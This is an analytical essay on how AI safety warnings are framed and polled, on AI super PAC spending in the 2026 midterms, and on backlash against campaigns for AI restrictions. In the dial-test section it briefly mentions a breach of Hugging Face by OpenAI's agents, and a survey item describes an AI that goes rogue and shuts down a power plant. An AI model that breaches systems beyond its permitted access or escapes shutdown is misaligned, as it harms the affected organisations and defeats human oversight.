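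A better test of the coalition will come in 2027. If Democrats bring to the floor a safety bill that does not preempt state laws, conservatives such as Hawley will have to decide whether to vote for it against Trump's wishes. If Democrats accept preemption to win Republican votes, the groups that fought the moratorium will have to decide whether to give up state laws in exchange for a federal one.

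## How AI warnings are framed and what the experiments show, 2023–2026

A ballot measure on data centres gives voters one question, but people who write a declaration have to choose which harm to put first and how precisely to state what they want. Message tests suggest that warnings about jobs, children and past incidents move people more than warnings about extinction. Nobody seems to have tested precision by inviting similar people to sign either a vague text or an exact one, so the evidence comes from the texts themselves and from polls. In one survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds when pollsters offered a milder rule, rather than no rule, as the alternative.

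### Which harm to put first

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each participant saw each message about three times on average.

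Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This kind of test ranks messages but cannot show how much any of them persuades, because it has no control group. Even the extinction messages might work better than no message. Each theme also had only three messages. One about a chatbot therapist lowered the mental health average, and a clumsy message could have done the same to the extinction average. The test also recorded only what people said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

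Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things that relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations come from other fields and that they have no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI. They worry about extinction themselves, so they had no wish to discredit the subject. But two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the result fits the strategy they recommend.

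Their strategy is to campaign on present harms to win rules, such as safety tests and audits, that would also help against catastrophes. They concede that the campaign could win parental controls for chatbots and go no further. Something similar happened with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which reduced the radioactive fallout getting into milk but did not require countries to give up any nuclear weapons.

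People may not be put off by the scale of extinction. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which also endorsed the declaration, and asked which harms should bring an AI company major financial penalties. Seventy percent of voters supported penalties if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, the same share if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent supported them for bad study help. When the survey described a particular event, voters were as willing to punish a company for a disaster as for one child's death. But the question let them assume that the disaster had happened, so it did not test the harder task of convincing people that one could happen.

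Warnings about concentrated power have done less well. Toscano and Stone showed people anonymous quotations, and 44 percent agreed with one from Senator Josh Hawley saying that AI works against the working man and installs "a rich and powerful elite". 60 percent agreed with one from Pope Leo XIV asking AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, though it is much harder to disagree with. Inequality was also among the weaker themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, except with people aged 25 to 34.

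National security arguments appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported national-security tests of the most capable models. But this was the least popular of eight versions of federal oversight, with 59 percent support overall. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71 percent support and was equally popular with both parties. Campaigners who switch to security language may gain a few Republicans but lose more people elsewhere.

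Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which each respondent heard about one candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Supporting liability for companies that harm children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state AI laws made little difference to Republicans nationally, but it hurt candidates with Republicans in the six states the survey concentrated on, especially Michigan and Louisiana. The researchers advise treating such answers with caution, since people are describing votes they have not cast.

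### A warning and an incident

In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

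For August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it spoke to new groups without random assignment. The test therefore cannot isolate the effect of the breach account, though that account may well have been what persuaded participants.

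If the result holds, it limits what an open letter can do. The conservatives in these groups were unmoved by a company head's warning about the company's own product, although such a warning should be persuasive because it is surprising. They were moved only when they heard about something that had happened. Campaigners cannot control when incidents occur, but they can publicize them.

Conservatives in both rounds also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

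### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it. Critics of this kind usually make two separate complaints, that warnings of extinction distract people from harms such as biased software and lost jobs, and that the warnings suit AI companies. An essay in Flux argues that raising the alarm about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing the damage its products are already doing.

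In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first complaint in three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they judged how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they judged all three.

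The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of present harms, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

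One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect, so the drop was probably due to chance.

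This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about bias or jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. But many critics are worried about legislators, journalists and funders, whose limited time and money make it harder for them to act on several issues at once than for a person to worry about them. No experiment has tested whether warnings about AI distract these groups, and the British government did devote its 2023 summit largely to the dangers of frontier AI.

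The second complaint fits the 2023 extinction statement much better than it fits later campaigns. Signing the statement required almost no sacrifice from company heads, and Altman later opposed a requirement for government approval of new models. The organisers of the 2026 declaration, however, kept the industry out and asked for legal liability and criminal penalties, which no company would want. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, criticised talk of runaway AI in 2023 but endorsed the declaration alongside people whose main fear is extinction. A warning can be sincere and still convenient for a company, so it is more useful to look at what the warning would require the company to do.

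### The 2021 proposal for a truce

Stix and Maas had proposed incompletely theorised agreements as a way round this quarrel two years before it became so public. They feared that a public fight between those worried about present harms and those worried about future systems would lead politicians to treat them as rival interest groups and stop listening to either.

They named several places to start, including military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. For example, someone who fears fake news written by language models and someone who fears the open release of something far more powerful could both support more caution about what researchers publish.

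Such an agreement is weakest when an unforeseen question comes up. Suppose consumer groups and safety researchers agree that companies must test every model before releasing it. A company then keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to develop the next one. The consumer groups may see no need for a test, since no customer can be hurt, while the safety researchers may think this is the most dangerous use. Their agreement doesn't settle whether to test the model, because they never discussed what the tests were for.

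Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named tests. This prevents an empty agreement but does not prepare the signers for new questions, which may even arise sooner because a narrow rule covers fewer cases. In June 2026, House members offered a federal safety law in exchange for suspending some state laws. The groups that had defended state laws together had never agreed on what they would accept in return.

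### Three texts and what a regulator could do with them

The best-known AI declarations since 2023 have become longer and more demanding, but only parts of the latest one are precise enough to enforce. The row on who might leave is a judgement based on what signers have said elsewhere.

| | 2023 extinction statement | 2025 superintelligence statement | 2026 Pro-Human declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
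| Main demand | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | 33 principles, including a similar prohibition, off switches and liability for developers |
| What a regulator could enforce | Nothing | Nothing, until somebody sets a limit that applies before a system exists | Labels, tests of chatbots and perhaps off switches |
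| Who might leave if it were more exact | Heads of AI companies | People who want superintelligence once it is safe, or people who never want it | Groups with doubts about liability, and conservatives who dislike federal agencies |
| Who decides when to lift the ban | There is no ban | The text does not say | The text does not say |

The 2023 statement made news largely because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They had not signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, so they would almost certainly have refused to sign a statement that asked for one.

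The superintelligence statement's definition would not help a regulator, because nobody can compare a system with all humans until it exists, and by then the company would already have broken the ban. The regulator would need something to measure beforehand, such as the computation used in training.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to the 2023 Bletchley summit, would cap training at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the same limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An international consortium would enforce the cap and be the only body allowed to exceed it. Its researchers and world leaders would decide when there was convincing evidence that going further was safe. The proposal at least specifies who decides, but it gives much of the decision to the researchers who would build the systems. The limit is also out of date, since Miotti described it as about the size of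 ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 had passed it by January 2025.

Some signers of the superintelligence statement might not support a cap that low. In the comments Hardin collects, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore says he wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases, and training such tools might well exceed the cap. Miotti also endorsed the 2026 declaration, so he seems to accept that broad support requires looser wording.

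Some of the declaration's principles would be easy to write into law. An official can check whether a chatbot identifies itself as artificial, or whether its maker tested it for effects on suicidal users, but there is no similar check for whether companies have "undue influence" over the rules.

The term "off switch" is imprecise and could mean controls built into the chips, a way to withdraw access to a model, or cutting the power to a building. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent of voters favoured a "guaranteed" off switch. But researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, so a law that required a literal guarantee might ban the most powerful systems altogether.

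The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration and supported its "animating vision," but wrote that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they became policy. Other groups may have had similar doubts and signed without mentioning them.

Both the 2025 and 2026 texts would keep superintelligence banned until there was a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Neither says which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or how to measure public support. If governments used a poll, the choice of question could determine whether support counted as strong.

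### How the question changes the answer

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online in February 2026, about two weeks before the institute published the declaration. One question asked them to choose between two approaches to AI. The first would keep humans in charge, protect children and relationships, ensure strong privacy rights and hold companies responsible for harms. The second would pursue fast progress, avoid heavy rules and let markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose the first and 10 percent the second. Support for the first was 89 percent among Harris voters and 73 percent among Trump voters.

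The first option combines several things most people want and lists no drawbacks. The second, at least as the institute summarises it, includes no reason for wanting speed, such as new medicines or staying ahead of China. A parent who cared only about chatbots and somebody who wanted to ban superintelligence would have chosen the same option, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of support for any single rule.

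In the poll's questions about single principles, 69 percent of respondents agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it, while 9 percent disagreed. This question comes closer to testing the declaration's wording, but it offered no alternative policy, and some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable.

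The AI Policy Institute gave voters alternatives, including a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered in June 2026 | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Most people who preferred a ban to no regulation apparently wanted some control over AI and chose the ban because it was the only control offered. But the standards in this survey included safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control, so they offered much of what people might want from a ban. If voters doubted that the standards would work, more of them might return to supporting a ban.

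In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A campaigner could accurately quote the 82 percent and an opponent the 21 percent. The questions describe somewhat different limits, but much of the gap probably comes from whether people were offered a milder option.

The same thing happened with data centres. Fifty-seven percent of respondents preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the data centre came with safety rules and job protections, and 47 percent preferred that option.

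The AI Policy Institute is not an impartial pollster either, as the title of its report suggests, and it recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join. But academic surveys support the general finding that people want rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for regulation across seven countries, and political ideology did not predict that support. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats called AI at least "somewhat" risky for society.

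The parties seem more divided when a question mentions a downside to regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but that Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation. The parties were only one to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions, which mentioned no such downside. So the polls consistently show that most Americans want binding rules, but the organisers' 69 percent is poor evidence that most would choose a ban over strict standards.

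### Support is not the same as votes

People who want a limit on AI may still vote based on other issues. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults in July and found that voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy, by a wide margin. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes another poll, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

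In April 2026, only 6 percent of senior Capitol Hill staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). If lawmakers agreed, a poll showing 80 percent support would have put little pressure on them.

Reports after the midterms seem to contradict each other. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1 percent.

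Both can be right, because the pollsters seem to have asked different questions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Someone who votes mainly on prices can also say that data centres mattered, especially if they blame one for their electricity bill. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for wider arguments about inequality and the power of technology companies, so people who vote against one may not be voting about AI safety.

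CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They could reject a data centre through a ballot measure without voting against their party. A Republican in Congress who opposes limits on AI has less to fear from these voters in a general election, though they could back a primary challenger who supports limits.

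## Opposition and backlash to AI restrictions, 2023–2026

Political committees focused on AI spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, some to punish supporters of AI rules and some to reward them. Members of Congress who took a side therefore had to consider donors as well as voters. Opponents have also accused campaigners for AI restrictions of self-interest and mocked their earlier warnings. Most of this opposition seems typical of what any campaign faces once it threatens somebody's income. There is little sign so far that it has left the campaigners worse off than if they had kept quiet.

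A backlash, by contrast, leaves a campaign further from its aim than when it began. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, campaigners lost something they had won and were roughly back where they started. The moratorium on state AI laws would have been a backlash if the Senate had not deleted it, because states would have had less power to regulate AI than before they passed any such laws.

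Four reactions could turn into a backlash, and each would leave different evidence.

| Reaction | Evidence that it is happening | Evidence that it has hurt the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Countermobilisation | Opponents organise after the campaign acts and give it as their reason | Politicians drop proposals they would otherwise have backed |
| Attacks on motives | Opponents argue about who gains from a rule | People who hear the charge stop supporting the same rule |
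| Lost trust in experts | Trust falls among people who learn that experts took a side | Those people also ignore the experts' findings |
| Partisanship | The gap between the parties' voters widens over several polls | One party's politicians vote against measures they used to support |

### The election money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

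Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks the network was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), none of it would necessarily have happened. The timing fits his account, but the founders also had a recent success to copy. In 2024, a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent tens of millions of dollars punishing candidates who wanted to regulate that industry. The founders might well have done the same as soon as any serious AI bill appeared, whoever backed it.

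Supporters of stronger AI safeguards responded within months with Public First, a network that has one arm for each party. By the end of June 2026, its nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, which its organisers credited to anger at the industry's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in all. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

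The two networks fought directly over a Manhattan congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million trying to keep him out of Congress. Safety groups spent $15 million to $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups one counts. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and promised to pursue the same AI policies in Congress.

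Bores finished second, but the industry got the same policy anyway. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the advertisements seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. The AI money may not have decided the race, since Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

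A super PAC can lose a race and still frighten other politicians. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, argued that the safety groups' spending had prevented this, and that Leading the Future came out of the race "not a particularly imposing force". Brad Carson of Public First called it a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Both men have an interest in saying so, but what candidates did next gives them some support. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Frightened candidates would not have run them, though it is harder to count the candidates who did keep quiet.

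Both networks had good records in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two races still to come, while Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. These figures are almost no evidence of influence, because both networks mostly chose candidates who were already likely to win.

Leading the Future mostly avoided the harder test of contested races in the November general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to such races. The network spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did the Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina. The network did better in Florida,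 where it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First supported his Republican opponent.

Public First's results differed by party. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Two newer groups attack AI money itself and draw partly on teachers' unions. Between them they opposed ten candidates, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed, and none of the ten won. Nine were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, and Gage warns that anyone who had simply supported Democrats and opposed Republicans would have had much the same record.

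Groups that want stricter rules outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's count, for a total of $72.3 million. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that AI groups had raised $175 million by February, more than twice either total. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

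Opponents of AI restrictions spent heavily, but they failed to stop the election of a Congress that Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects to want heavier regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Their campaign still affected the safety groups, which took a great deal of money from an AI company and its employees to counter it. This made the groups' motives easier to question.

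### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was normal, and that industries often seek out regulation to keep competitors away. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described a kind of coalition that makes capture easier. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which made the ban respectable, and bootleggers quietly favoured it because it removed their legal competition.

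Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in an essay in June 2023, days after the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that autumn. In the best-known version, on 14 October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei replied a week later that managing AI's effects should be about "policy over politics", and listed the company's work with the administration (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025)).

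That reply did not really address the economics. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That would be half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, so it would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on compliance. A company in that position could support the law for entirely selfish reasons.

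Amodei gave a better answer in a post that August, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold. In the example above, exempting companies that earn less than $500 million would mean no company paid more than 1 percent of its revenue. That removes most of the harm to start-ups, but it does less for a company just above the threshold that is trying to catch up with Anthropic.

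The charge is also stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models compete directly with Anthropic's products, and strict safety rules would probably affect them most because a developer cannot withdraw one after discovering that it is dangerous. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban.

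Sacks also argues that company heads who want to slow down can do it without the government's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic's delay in November partly answered this argument. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so they can't safely coordinate a slowdown without the government.

None of this shows whether the danger is real, just as a bootlegger's support for Sunday closing is not evidence of whether drink is harmful. The accusers have interests too, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that new rules might cost money. Dismissing everyone with a financial interest would exclude nearly everyone in the debate.

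### Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both sides disliked it. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected to the bill's threshold, which treated any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

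He had a point. California's frontier law sets its threshold ten times higher. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Because the price of computing keeps falling, a fixed computation threshold covers smaller companies every year unless lawmakers raise it or add a revenue threshold.

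Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was too weak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), they compared it unfavourably with the main bill before Congress. The outside evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove about a model nobody has used yet. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the part about state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

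Sacks objected that the bill covered too many companies, while the safety advocates objected that its rules for those companies were too weak. Both objections could be correct, so criticism from both sides does not show that the bill was about right.

The episode suggests that a company's support helps a call for limits when the rule would put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals, or when others wrote the rule and the company merely accepts it. The 60- to 90-day wait between models that Amodei wants meets the first condition, because it would fall hardest on whichever company is ahead. Support does more harm than good when the company writes a weaker rule than legislators were already considering. That gives even people who share the company's worries reason to question its motives. The new bill also overrode state laws, which the rest of the alliance had spent a year and a half defending.

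It is less clear whether the accusation has changed anyone's mind. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 1 December 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals, but Republican leaders opposed such rules long before Anthropic's motives became an issue. Nobody seems to have tested the accusation's effect by describing the same rule to two groups of voters and telling only one group that an AI company supports it.

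### When scientists take sides

Most of the famous signers are scientists, who face a different risk, the loss of public trust. The clearest evidence comes from a study of the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), the economist Floyd Zhang had 4,260 Americans read either about the endorsement or, as a control, about the journal's new visual design in the summer of 2021. Zhang then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them articles about COVID-19.

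Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general a little less. Biden supporters' views hardly changed. The endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the two candidates, so the journal gained almost nothing and lost readers it wanted to reach during a pandemic. Its editors replied that they would endorse candidates again when necessary.

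Supporting a policy is different from supporting a candidate. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a post by an invented climate scientist. In some he only reported a finding or described the risks, and in others he called for action on climate change in general, for limits on emissions from coal plants, or for more nuclear power plants. His credibility was equally high in every version except the one calling for nuclear plants, where it was lower.

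This is fairly good news for signers of AI letters, who mostly ask for action and seldom endorse candidates. Vague texts aren't necessarily safer. The one version that did damage asked for something specific, but so did the coal version, which did no harm. The damage more likely came from people disliking the idea of new nuclear plants. If so, scientists can safely ask for mandatory safety tests, which are popular, but take more of a risk when they ask for a permanent ban.

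The election money is closer to what *Nature* did. Anthropic researchers gave to committees that supported particular candidates, and although those committees backed both parties, the winners were mostly Democrats. A Republican who hears about this may treat the researchers' next safety finding the way Trump supporters treated *Nature*'s articles. Republicans' trust in scientists had already dropped. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 66 percent in 2024, while the share of Democrats barely changed. AI had little to do with that fall. I know of no survey that tracks trust in AI researchers before and after they signed a public statement.

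### Do extreme tactics hurt moderates?

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could help moderates by making them look reasonable or hurt them by making the whole cause look dangerous, and experiments have found both effects.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described various protests to 3,399 people in six experiments. Extreme actions, such as blocking roads or damaging property, made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told 2,772 people about a moderate group and varied what a more radical group in the same movement was doing. When the radicals used extreme tactics, people supported the moderates more, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme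 demands without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

The results are compatible, because protesters who block a road can lose support, some of which goes to a milder group. This may have happened in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, mainly among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, the study had no control group, and the increase was small.

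Violent protest seems more likely to cause a backlash. The political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near black-led protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers, moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats. Violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly enough to elect Richard Nixon. This shift was a backlash in the full sense because it helped put opponents of the protesters' aims in power.

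Protest against AI has been small and mostly peaceful. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 a protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from someone previously involved with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether such protests help or hurt the more moderate AI groups. If Simpson and colleagues are right about demands, Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence will not by itself make a testing requirement look mild to voters, though it may for a senator who has to choose between bills. The results on violence are a better guide to the risks campaigners face, because people could associate a single attack with every group that has warned about extinction.

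### Has AI become a partisan issue?

The gap between Republican and Democratic voters in concern about AI has narrowed. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent, and surveys from 2026 still show the two parties about equally worried.

Republicans and Democrats do differ when a question mentions the government. In 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This gap probably reflects who was president more than views on AI, and it may reverse when a Democrat holds the office.

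Politicians have split along party lines over AI faster than their voters have. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described candidates from both parties winning local races by campaigning against AI. A year later, Democrats were running most of the advertisements on the issue, Trump had called the fear of extinction a hoax, and Sacks had called public alarm "a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Most of the Republicans Public First had hoped would be its allies in Congress had lost.

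Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Voters took years to follow their politicians, so the narrow partisan gap on AI in 2026 may not last until 2030.

One important difference is that some Republicans are trying to win the issue back. Two days after the midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wrote that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should turn the White House accord into law before 2028 (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). The accord requires little of anyone, but a party that competes on AI safety is easier to bargain with than one that denies there is a problem.

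### Warnings that come too early

A warning that seems to fail might make people ignore the next one. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

AI's own well-known false alarm came in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. OpenAI released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate the risks. OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment in caution. Releasing the model once the evidence looked reassuring was arguably how such an experiment should end, though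 few people remember it that way.

The letters of 2023 seem to have done less damage. The pause letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so nothing in it was proved false when that period ended. Opponents still treated the warnings as failed predictions. In August 2025, Sacks wrote that the "doomer" story of a sudden leap to superhuman AI had been wrong. On the other side of the debate, Amodei has to explain why a slowdown makes sense in 2026 when he thinks it did not in 2023.

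In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 52 percent in August 2023 to 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. If the letters had exhausted the public's patience, that share should have fallen. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the results could hide a fall in concern about extinction. People could also see what new models did at work and in their children's schools, so they were not relying mainly on the letters.

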